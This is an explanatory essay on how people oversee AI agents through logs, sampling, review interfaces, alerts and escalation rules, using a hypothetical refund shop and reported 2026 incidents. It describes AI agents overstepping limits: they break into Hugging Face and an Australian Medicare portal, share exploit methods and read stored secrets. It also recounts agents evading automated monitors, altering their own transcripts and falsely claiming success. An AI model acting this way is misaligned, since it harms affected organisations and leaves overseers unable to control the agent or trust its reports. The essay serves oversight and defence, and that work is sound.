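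Triggered reading means reading a log because a particular event occurred. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that a monitoring system should treat an agent that tries another route after a denial as a red flag. For the shop, this would mean reading 15 transcripts a week, which would take less than an hour. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a more elaborate version. Software first looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. AI readers then examine the model's reasoning and tool calls, and further agents can go through the whole transcript to decide whether a person needs to step in. Most runs never reach the more resource-intensive stages.

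Triggers catch only the kinds of behavior that someone thought to look for. Arora says current monitoring tends to miss, among other things, slow and persistent attempts that never look dramatic and the use of a permitted tool for an unintended purpose. According to The Indian Express, METR has found that a monitor checking each action can fail because the action falls outside its criteria, never reaches it, evades detection or is wrongly cleared by a human reviewer.

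A team that reads only flagged runs can't estimate how many bad runs its triggers miss, so it also has to read a random sample of the unflagged ones. This sample is too small to catch rare disasters, as the arithmetic above shows. But it does put an upper bound on the number missed, and it is where reviewers are most likely to find a common problem that nobody anticipated.

Even a random sample can miss a problem if reviewers look at one run at a time. Arora said that in the Hugging Face incident no agent looked suspicious individually, and the danger emerged only in the group as a whole. When agents share a message board, a storage service or a customer's account, it makes sense to sample these resources and read together all the runs that used each one.

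### The cost of reading afterwards

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began working back month by month through its training and testing records to find other cases in which its agents had overstepped. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* gives the fullest account. The records come to about 50 petabytes, and OpenAI estimates that a person would need some 66 million years to read that much plain text. The review uses about 7,000 processors and costs more than half a million dollars a day. After a broad search, AI readers narrow down the results in three passes, and human investigators then look at each remaining case.

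The daily cost is about three dollars per processor per hour, so it probably covers only computing, not the investigators' pay. A month at that rate costs at least 15 million dollars. OpenAI has said the review could take months, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026).

The delay may matter more to the organisations affected. In June, OpenAI's agents accessed several Australian government websites in unauthorised ways. One of the tasks was to research public spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, and a correct answer would not have shown how the agent obtained it. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August and notified the agencies between 10 and 24 September. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations in all, though it stresses that a notice does not mean private data was accessed.

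A random sample of 3,000 logs would have taken far less work and let OpenAI estimate how common such behaviour was. But to tell each organisation what had happened to it, OpenAI has to find every case. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* argues that reviewers looking for rare incidents, such as an agent deleting a database, should worry most about missing one, since people can weed out false alarms by hand. A month into the review, OpenAI had found no other compromise on the scale of the one at Hugging Face. That finding is only as reliable as the AI passes that filter out records before people see them. People could check those passes by reading a random sample of the rejected records.

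The review was possible only because OpenAI had kept the records. A completion rate could not have shown whose access controls an agent had bypassed.

The refund shop could face the same task on a smaller scale. A year of refunds produces 520,000 transcripts, which would take 26,000 hours to read, or about 13 people working full-time for a year. If the shop's event records include authority, denials and amounts, searching those fields might reduce the reading to a few hundred transcripts.

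### Matching the detail to the decision

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends deciding the purpose of an analysis before starting it. An overseer usually needs the analysis to make a decision, so the amount of detail can depend on how much harm a wrong decision would do. A summary statistic is enough for a decision that is easy to reverse, as long as someone has recently checked the counting rule against a sample of transcripts. People need to read the logs if one case could change the decision, if the statistic depends on a disputed label, or if it was designed without the overseer's question in mind.

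| Decision at the refund shop | Detail needed |
|---|---|
| How many staff to schedule next week | Counts of cases by group |
| Whether to restore the previous version of the agent | Success rates by group, plus 20 to 30 failed transcripts |
| Whether to raise the agents' refund limit to 500 dollars | Every known breach of authority, a risk-weighted sample of large refunds and a random sample of the rest |
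| Whether to promise that serious errors affect fewer than one case in 1,000 | About 3,000 logs without a serious error, or a reliable check on every case |
| Whom to compensate after a fault | The full record of every case that the fault could have affected |

Overseers often realize they need more detail only after seeing a figure, so each figure should link to the runs behind it. If the head of customer service selects "810 of 1,000", she should be able to see the counting rule, the 190 failures sorted by size of loss, a random sample of the successes, and any cases the software left out. The successes matter because the outcome check may have wrongly passed some refunds. The software should draw the sample, since a vendor or team that picks its own examples will tend to pick good ones.

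The link should lead to a fixed list of runs rather than a new search, because a new search may give a different total after someone corrects a label or updates the rule. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that the log also include the grader's input, instructions and decision. With those, another person can dispute a label and recalculate the figure without rerunning the agent. The shop should keep each label and the reason for it after deleting the conversation. Otherwise, an auditor who follows the link next quarter will find only case numbers.

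## Do people find errors from traces, summaries and dashboards?

Linking a figure to the runs behind it helps only if the person who opens a run notices what went wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies with 12 participants each. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft Research. The participants all worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents, so other people might do worse. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser, runs code and works with files. Its trace lists the plan, every action and some summaries, next to screenshots of the browser.

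### Errors that people missed in a step-by-step trace

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. The result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in an online cart, five of ten to collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site, and ten of twelve to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In total, 16 of 31 supervised attempts ended with a wrong result.

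In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it.

The one failure with the pizza is the simplest. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. According to the trace, the agent had put three items in the cart, but the cart in the browser held two. The participant could have checked the cart but relied on the agent's description of it.

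Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to accept what an automated system tells them even when it is wrong. A related concept, situation awareness, means perceiving and understanding what is going on around a system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) takes this concept from Mica Endsley's work in the 1990s. It also draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", in which she argued that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. In a study of Magentic-UI, participants wanted to leave the system running and come back later because it was slow, but one said it was hard to follow again after missing a point.

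### Why a reasonable process persuades

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand and asked 12 people, eight of them from the first study, to judge finished runs. The flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. The citation design was a short text with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with ticks beside those the agent had met. It also listed the assumptions the agent had made.

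| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

The specification looks best, but each design was tested on different tasks, and the specification's may have been easier to judge. People also spent longer on it and went back to the full trace more often, and this extra checking may have helped as much as the design did.

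Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But reasonable steps are weak evidence of a correct answer, because most errors occur within a step and leave the sequence unchanged. Suppose a customer of the refund shop in Norway returns a lamp that cost 600 kroner, about 60 dollars, and the agent enters a refund of 600 dollars. The sum is above the agents' limit, so a supervisor has to decide whether to approve it. A flowchart would show her an identity check, an order look-up, a reading of the policy and a refund, which are the same steps she would see for a correct refund.

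Sensible-looking steps are weak evidence that a run is correct if the steps in wrong runs usually look sensible too. Suppose 80% of runs are correct, and the steps look sensible in 95% of correct runs and 90% of wrong ones. After seeing sensible steps, the supervisor should raise her estimate that the run is correct from 80% to only 0.76 ÷ (0.76 + 0.18), or about 81%.

The process can still matter a great deal. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent's figures fell within the permitted margin, but when the scientists reviewed how it had worked, they found that it had used one fly to stand for the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average. On other data, the same shortcut could have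 produced a badly wrong answer.

For another task, a lead researcher at the laboratory used a better kind of display, a plot of the positions of a fly's left and right front legs over time. The legs of a walking fly alternate, so if the two lines don't, the agent has analysed the wrong data. But if the agent shifts every label by one video frame, the plot still looks plausible.

### A faster interface that left as many errors undetected

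In the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace. Selecting a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four runs with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface, and half the agent's answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per run and could use a browser to check.

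| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the published averages. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because people rejected two fewer right answers. They missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface.

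The confidence figures are more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a manager could have asked for a second opinion on the doubtful cases. That difference disappeared with the new interface.

The researchers suggest that the green ticks may be partly to blame. They based each tick on the agent's trace, so if the trace wrongly showed a requirement as met, the reader saw a tick beside it. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

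### What a study of 12 people can show

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report their results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. For confidence in missed errors, the difference is 1.18 points and the standard deviation is about 1.34, which gives 0.88. A correction for small samples lowers this to 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

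| Effect of the new interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time when people caught an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time over all runs | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Accuracy over all runs | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Only the last interval excludes zero, and only narrowly. The researchers calculated nine such intervals, so one result like this could be due to chance. The time saved is also uncertain because the 13 errors people caught with one interface may not be the same 13 they caught with the other.

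The study gives no evidence that the new interface helps people catch more errors, but it is too small to show that it doesn't. If people catch 13 of 24 errors, the true detection rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 35% to 72%, so the study might well have missed an improvement of 20 percentage points.

Twelve participants are enough to discover what kinds of mistakes people make. If a quarter of users would be fooled by a sensible-looking plan, the chance of seeing this at least once among 12 people is 1 − 0.75^12, or 97%. Participants' explanations for their mistakes are therefore probably the most reliable findings of the three studies.

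### How developers review agents' work

Developers seem to rely on similar reasoning at work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, like the researchers. They put effort into setting limits and agreeing a plan before a run, and into reviewing the code afterwards, but they rarely watched an agent at work. They used four shortcuts when reviewing:

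- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasons and its summary of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. One developer, faced with an unfamiliar code library, said he usually had to take the model's word.

Relying on the plan is the same mistake participants made with the flowchart. Relying on tests is much more defensible, because a test can fail when the code is wrong, but several developers said that this shortcut was only as good as the tests. Tests cover only what someone thought to test, and if the agent wrote them, it may have built the same misunderstanding into both the tests and the code.

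The developers adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that other teams would depend on, while another let agents "run wild" on demonstrations. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary because there is more material than anyone can read. That seems fair, although interviews cannot show how many errors the developers missed by taking shortcuts. These developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which makes review easier.

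### Can people do the job they are given?

Passi and Singh argue that putting a person in charge of an agent achieves little unless that person understands what the agent can do, can see what it is doing, can control it, and can step in early enough. In one of their examples, five agents exchanged 90 messages while working on a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Anyone auditing the answer would have had to read 7,230 words, which takes about half an hour. Passi and Singh don't claim that people are incapable of oversight; they blame the companies that build and deploy agents for giving users responsibility without the means to exercise it.

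Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that overseeing agents gradually weakens the attention and skill that the job requires. They also worry about a feedback loop in which tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident, developers train agents on those approvals, and the agents learn to produce confident reports that discourage scrutiny.

The opposing view is that better tools, such as clearer explanations, traces and logs, will solve this problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but doubt that any display can make up for fatigue, lack of expertise or a manager who rewards speed.

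The evidence gives the optimists limited support. People using the redesigned interface still missed nearly half the wrong answers, even though its design built on two earlier studies. But none of these studies tested a version whose ticks came from an independent outcome check, which would remove the most obvious cause of false confidence.

The claim that oversight degrades the overseer's abilities is plausible but largely untested for agents. Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on research into other kinds of automation and AI use, including work on endoscopists and essay writers. The three Microsoft studies used one-hour sessions, so they can't show a decline over months. The sources are also less independent than they look, since Samir Passi co-wrote both critiques and the developer study.

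Catching 13 of 24 errors is still useful. If the refund shop's supervisors caught half the wrong refunds above the limit, they would save the shop a lot of money. But the shop would be wrong to raise the agents' limit to 50,000 dollars on the assumption that a supervisor will catch every error.

### Designing a report for finding errors

The supervisor deciding on the Norwegian lamp needs a report that looks different from the report on a correct refund. It might contain this:

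| Requirement or assumption | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The customer bought the lamp | Confirmed | Order record |
| The lamp has come back | Not found | No scan from the warehouse |
| The refund equals the price paid | Contradicted | Paid 600 kroner, refund 600 dollars |
| The customer wants money, not a replacement | Assumed | The message does not mention it |

Most importantly, the status should come from the order system, the warehouse and the payment company. If it comes from the agent's account, the table will repeat the agent's mistakes in a more convincing form. The table should also separate "not found" from "contradicted", because the supervisor can resolve a "not found" by waiting for the parcel.

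Reports should list an agent's assumptions separately because an agent can make a consequential choice without making an error. In the aquarium example, the agent assumed that the family did not live in the state, and only two of the 12 participants noticed. Participants in the later studies valued the list of assumptions, and one suggested putting the most important first.

Each line of the report should link to the step behind it, since people felt lost when they saw requirements without the process. When an agent redoes its work, the report should also mark what changed, because developers complained that they had to review all the code again after every correction in case the agent had altered something else.

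For the largest refunds, the shop could have the supervisor check the receipt and enter the amount she expects before she sees the agent's figure. Mitchell and colleagues recommend committing to an answer first because people tend to drift towards a number they have already seen. This step would probably have stopped the 60,000-dollar refund that a supervisor approved in a batch. They warn that users may dislike the extra work. If the shop required it for every refund, supervisors would soon enter amounts without thinking.

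### Testing a report with planted errors

The shop can find out whether its reports work by planting known errors and counting how many its reviewers find. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries and cite research on airport baggage screening, where software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures. The controlled study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues is a good model for comparing two report designs:

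1. Take completed runs whose outcome someone has verified, copy them, and put one realistic error in some of the copies. Include wrong sums, false claims and missing steps.
2. Mix them with sound runs, and don't tell reviewers which are which.
3. Give every reviewer both designs, with different runs in each, and vary the order and the pairing of runs with designs.
4. Ask what is wrong, how sure the reviewer is and what they would do about it.
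5. Count the planted errors found and the sound runs rejected, and record the time taken.

Counting the sound runs that reviewers reject matters because a reviewer who rejects everything will find every error. Asking reviewers what is wrong with a run prevents credit for lucky guesses. Asking what they would do about it tests their judgement as well as their ability to notice the problem. The OpenAI staff who handled the June alert, for example, had seen the suspicious activity and let the test continue.

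The test needs more than 24 planted errors per design. Suppose the shop wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the detection rate from 54% to 74%. The usual formula gives (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.54 × 0.46 + 0.74 × 0.26) ÷ 0.20², or about 86 per design. Twelve reviewers judging eight planted errors with each design would provide 96 judgements per design, but judgements by the same person tend to be alike, so 96 is close to the minimum. Detecting a ten-point rise would take about 375 per design.

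The shop can also plant errors in everyday work. If it adds five altered runs a week to the 100 that its staff review, it will have planted 60 after 12 weeks. Suppose the staff find 36 of these, or 60%, along with 18 real errors. The runs they read then probably contained about 30 real errors. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful if the same person invents all the planted errors and reviewers learn that person's habits. The software must also prevent altered refunds from being paid and keep the altered runs out of the shop's statistics.

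Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss canaries (planted errors) should get a break, a change of task or more training. They also point out that testing reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the scores to judge staff. If that happened, reviewers would have a reason to look for planted errors at the expense of real ones.

None of these studies tested a dashboard that covers many agents, and the evidence on that is mostly anecdotal. *Human guided agentic research*, a research agenda on the forum LessWrong, describes researchers who struggle to manage even a handful of agents and fail to notice when the agents exploit flaws in how their work is scored. The refund shop could test its dashboard by loading a copy of last week's data with a planted fault, such as 47 refunds missing from the log or one refund 1,000 times too large, and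 giving the head of customer service ten minutes to decide what, if anything, to do.

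## Who should be told what, and how soon?

By seven on a Friday evening, agents at the refund shop have sent nine refunds, totaling $720, to one account within an hour. The payment company can cancel the refunds until midnight. Even a clear report is no use if it reaches the head of customer service on Monday, or an evening clerk who isn't allowed to cancel a payment.

### Recipients and their decisions

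What people need from a report depends on what they can decide.

| Recipient | Decision they can take | What they need | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who set the task | Accept the result, correct it or cancel | The result, anything left undone, any choice the agent made for them | Before a step that is hard to reverse, and at the end |
| Operating team | Correct, restrict or stop the agent | Event records, transcripts, the agent's version | At once for a breach of authority, daily for ordinary failures |
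| Security staff | Cut off access, replace passwords, preserve evidence | Accounts and systems involved, times, whether the activity continues | At once, day or night |
| Executives and board | Pause or expand the use of agents, spend money, accept a risk | Harm so far, worst plausible outcome, options, open questions | The same day for a severe incident, otherwise monthly or quarterly |
| People or firms harmed | Protect themselves and claim a remedy | What happened to them, what they can do now, whom to contact | As soon as they could do something useful, then regular updates |

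The operating team and security staff may need different reports on the same event. For the nine refunds, the operating team wants to know which version of the agent issued them and which rule it misapplied. Security staff want to know who owns the account and whether that person controls others. An event that doesn't clearly belong to either team is easily overlooked. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that responding may take specialists from several teams. A simple precaution is to report every unexplained breach of permissions to both teams and make one of them responsible for it.

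Executives rarely need a transcript. They make decisions that nobody below them can, such as whether to keep testing a model with its usual safeguards switched off. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, guidance for government and large companies, recommends making a named executive accountable for the risks of an organisation's own use of AI. It also recommends that boards tolerate brief outages of internet services so that staff can fix weaknesses faster. Boards could usefully extend that tolerance to outages caused by stopping an agent, since an engineer who expects blame for the outage will hesitate to stop the agent.

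People outside the organisation need whatever information helps them limit the damage. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its software-storage service. The next day, it told JFrog, which develops the software, about the weakness the agents had used. JFrog needed enough technical detail to fix its product.

### The parts of the delay

Detection delay has four parts, and the time taken to act comes on top. Here is how the Friday evening might go.

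| Part | Ends when | At the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The event is in the log | 19:20, because the log updates every half hour |
| Flagging | Software or a person marks it as worth attention | 20:00, when an hourly check runs |
| Reading | A person has opened the flag and understood it | 21:10, after the clerk finishes other work |
| Escalation | Someone with authority to act knows | 22:30, when the clerk reaches a supervisor |
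| Action | The agent has stopped or someone has limited the harm | 22:45, when the supervisor cancels the payments |

The supervisor acts 75 minutes before the deadline. Running the shop's check every minute instead of every hour would have saved about 40 minutes. Letting the clerk cancel suspicious payments would have saved 80 minutes and cost less to set up. Companies tend to buy faster monitoring software, but it helps only if recording or flagging is the slow part.

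### How much delay is tolerable?

How soon to tell an overseer depends on how fast the harm grows. If a faulty agent costs a shop 100 dollars an hour and the shop can bear a loss of 10,000 dollars, it has 100 hours to find the fault. If the total loss instead starts at 100 dollars and doubles every hour, the shop reaches its limit after log₂(10,000 ÷ 100), or about 6.6 hours. If the shop could bear ten times the loss, it would gain 900 hours in the first case but only about 3.3 hours in the second.

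Harm can grow quickly when agents share what they find. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that METR found that after one agent worked out how to get data from Hugging Face, hundreds of others were using its method within hours. A daily report might be fine for one agent working alone, but it would be too slow for a group that can spread methods this fast.

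How soon to report also depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. The nine refunds cost nothing if the supervisor cancels them at 23:55 but perhaps the full 720 dollars if she tries ten minutes later, so she needs the report in time to act before midnight. Even when harm is as sudden as the deletion at PocketOS, or can't be undone, like a password leak, a prompt report can help with the aftermath. It can let staff save a backup before newer data overwrites it, or let the password's owner change it.

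### Where OpenAI lost time in the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's technical report gives enough dates to locate most of the delays. The last column is an interpretation of its chronology.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response | Where time was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Leaders of incident response still did not know about the board in early July | Escalation |
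| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Action |
| 5 July | A second alert led responders to the compromised storage service | Staff took it offline that day, and tests resumed on 7 July | Escalation |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI did not notice | Flagging |
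| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | On 17 July OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data | Reading |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 | Action |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | The two companies compared evidence and found the link | |

When the alert came on 27 June, the on-call staff did not know that agents had gained administrator access to the storage service the day before. Responders found the signs of this only on 5 July. The test was also meant to measure hacking ability, so suspicious network activity may have looked like part of the exercise.

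In July, more people learned the technical facts than learned what they meant. Over two days, staff removed a shared password and blocked the weak points they knew about, a sensible response to a software fault. Leaders who did not know that the agents were exchanging messages had little reason to expect them to look for another way. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. OpenAI had trained some of these agents while the old board and the internet access were available, so the delay may have taught them the behaviour as well as giving them the opportunity for it.

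The main problem between 11 and 13 July was probably flagging events rather than recording them, since investigators later reconstructed many of them to the minute. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports METR and Redwood Research's finding that the agents evaded automated checks but put less effort into avoiding people. Agents also altered transcripts of their own activity. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced, which looks for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made that judgement after studying the incident closely.

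When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI asked whether it was a victim, having no particular reason yet to suspect that it was the cause. The two companies learned that it was by comparing their findings. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and its own investigation had uncovered the address of OpenAI's storage service. Neither company could have established the link so quickly alone.

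The alert of 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI, and responders took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the tests. According to the chronology, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. A pause within an hour of the alert could have prevented that.

It is less clear that a different decision in June would have prevented the breach at Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's headline, OpenAI said that earlier signals could have prevented it, but OpenAI actually said they could have led to an earlier response. Stopping one test would not have repaired the storage service or stopped other tests, though that might have happened if someone had also explained to the company's leaders what the agents were doing.

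### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, much of the delay came after OpenAI knew what its agent had done. Early on 19 June Australian time (18 June UTC), the agent was researching medical spending when it entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what happened next.

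| Step | Date in Australia | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team had documented the access | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The agency's cybersecurity staff saw the email | 11 September | 1.5 days |
| The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials knew | 19 September | About 7.5 days |

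The whole chain took about 92 days. OpenAI found the access only because it began reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face incident, so most of the first 54 days were a flagging delay. The next 29 were largely OpenAI's choice. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and said that the company's response "was not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information.

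During those 29 days, the agency could not repair a weakness it did not know about or search its own logs while the events were fresh. The name of the portal and the date of the access would have been enough for it to start. An early notice may turn out to be wrong, and people who receive a stream of vague warnings will stop reading them. These reasons for waiting were weaker here because the sender was the only party likely to find the problem. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email.

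The email was also delayed because OpenAI sent it to an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day, and the email waited almost 36 hours. It described a "security vulnerability", and staff treated it as a technical weakness to confirm and repair, which they did by 15 September. A message with the subject "Our AI agent entered your system on 19 June" would probably have reached senior officials sooner.

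A useful early notice covers what happened to the recipient's systems, what the sender does not yet know, what the recipient can do now, and when the next update will come. The sender should address it to a named person, ask them to confirm receipt, and call if they have not confirmed within a few hours.

OpenAI has since promised to notify affected parties immediately, and Anthropic told the inquiry that it would do so "within a matter of days, or sooner". Both commitments are voluntary. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, including one to consider mandatory reporting with a time limit. The government did not publish the review's findings, so the released correspondence is the best public evidence of where the delays occurred.

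### Alert thresholds and alert fatigue

Lowering the threshold for an alert flags more problems, but someone has to check each alert. Suppose the refund shop issues ten seriously wrong refunds a week and its staff have ten hours a week to check alerts. At ten minutes per alert, they can check 60 a week.

| Alert on refunds above | Alerts a week | Wrong refunds among them | Wrong refunds in the alerts staff can check |
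|---|---|---|---|
| 200 dollars | 300 | 9 | About 2 |
| 500 dollars | 60 | 8 | 8 |
| 1,000 dollars | 12 | 5 | 5 |

The most sensitive setting does worst because staff have time to check only one alert in five and don't know which to choose. They could check the largest refunds first, but that would in practice raise the threshold.

Research in hospitals suggests that people check the 60th alert less carefully than the first, which the table doesn't account for. People respond less to alerts when they receive too many, especially unhelpful ones, a problem usually called alert fatigue. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, counted more than 2.5 million alarms from patient monitors in five intensive care units over 31 days. They examined 12,671 alarms for irregular heartbeats and judged 88.8% of them false.

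*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) found that among 112 primary-care clinicians, the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during the same patient visit. Clinicians were also less likely to accept repeated reminders. The researchers found no evidence that clinicians became less responsive to a new alert over time, so the number of alerts competing for attention may matter more than boredom.

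Agents' overseers work in different conditions, so the 30% figure may not apply to them. But the remedies are easy enough to try. The shop can combine the nine refunds into one alert and stop repeating an alert once someone has taken charge of it. It should also track what staff do with each kind of alert. If the last 50 alerts about refunds in foreign currencies led to no action, alerts of that kind belong in a daily summary. Alerts for a rare disaster can be worth sending even if most are false, provided there are few of them.

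Alert fatigue should not be the default explanation for missed warnings. OpenAI's staff did investigate the June alert, and fewer alerts might not have changed their decision.

### Immediate alerts, daily digests and periodic reviews

Reporting at fixed intervals adds a delay of half the interval on average and the whole interval at worst. A daily digest adds about 12 hours on average and a quarterly review about six and a half weeks, not counting the time until someone reads them.

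Immediate alerts suit events where an hour's delay matters and the recipient can act. They interrupt people, and a shop that sends them at night must pay someone to answer. Daily digests suit problems that are individually small but need attention within days, such as a batch of failed foreign refunds. Seeing these problems together can also reveal a common cause that separate alerts would hide. Periodic reviews suit slow changes and questions about the controls themselves, such as whether supervisors approve more refunds than they used to.

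One event may belong in an alert, a digest and a review. The nine refunds need an alert on Friday evening. Saturday's digest might show that three other accounts also received several refunds, though fewer. At the quarterly review, overseers could ask why the agents can send so many refunds to one account. Problems arise when an urgent message arrives through a slow channel, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did.

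### An escalation rule

An escalation rule settles in advance who must act on an alert, by when and with what powers. Under its revised procedure, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after monitoring flags concerning activity. Responders receive the most severe alerts at any hour and may end the experiment. If the teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. People still have to order the pause, so it is less automatic than CyberScoop's account suggests. OpenAI says it is building software to stop tests when nobody responds.

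A version for the refund shop might read:

1. The rule applies when an agent exceeds its authority, when one account receives more than five refunds in an hour, or when a single refund exceeds 1,000 dollars.
2. The supervisor named on the rota owns the alert. Software telephones her at once and telephones a named deputy if she has not answered within ten minutes.
3. The owner has 30 minutes from the alert to show that it is false. If she cannot, she stops the agent.
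4. She may stop the agent and cancel payments without asking anyone. If nobody has answered after 30 minutes, the software stops the agent.
5. She tells security staff at once and the head of customer service within an hour. The shop tells affected customers within a day of identifying them.
6. Only the head of customer service may restart the agent, after reading what happened and what has changed.

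Under this rule, the agent stops by default unless someone shows that it is safe to continue. This will cause some unnecessary stops, but they may be worth it. Suppose an hour's pause costs 300 dollars in staff time, while the suspected fault could cost 30,000 dollars in that hour. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real exceeds 300 ÷ 30,000, or 1%. The calculation would be different for an agent that schedules ambulances, because pausing it could be dangerous. Such an agent needs a fallback, such as staff who can take over, before anyone gives software the power to stop it.

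The rule also has to define a false positive. OpenAI's responders in June could have called the alert a false positive because the activity came from a test of hacking skills, not an outside attacker. A stricter definition would prevent this by counting an alert as a false positive only if the activity did not happen or the agent's written permissions allowed it. The supervisor can check this quickly in the event record's authority field.

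A 30-minute deadline that starts with the alert doesn't limit the delay before the alert. In the Medicare case, the 30 minutes would have started in August, almost two months after the access. The shop should therefore report the time from event to flag separately from the time from flag to action, because a fast response could otherwise hide slow detection.

Restarting tests deserves as much care as stopping them. When OpenAI's tests resumed on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the agents had been doing. If OpenAI had required one of them to read and sign an explanation first, someone with the authority to keep the tests paused would have learned about the message board.

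## Can an agent's account of its own work be trusted?

Users often read only an agent's closing message, and the refund shop's dashboard also relies partly on what its agents report. In 2026, several groups of researchers compared agents' statements with records of what the agents had done and found that false claims were common.

The simplest way to check an agent's account is to compare it with the end state. Advani (2026) did this for two agent benchmarks in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* and found false-success rates from 13% to 89%, depending on the model. On one benchmark, agents looked up information, changed nothing and then claimed to have finished. This check works for a refund, which results in a payment that can be verified, but not for a task like reading 300 contracts, which leaves the end state unchanged.

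### How OverclaimBench measured reading

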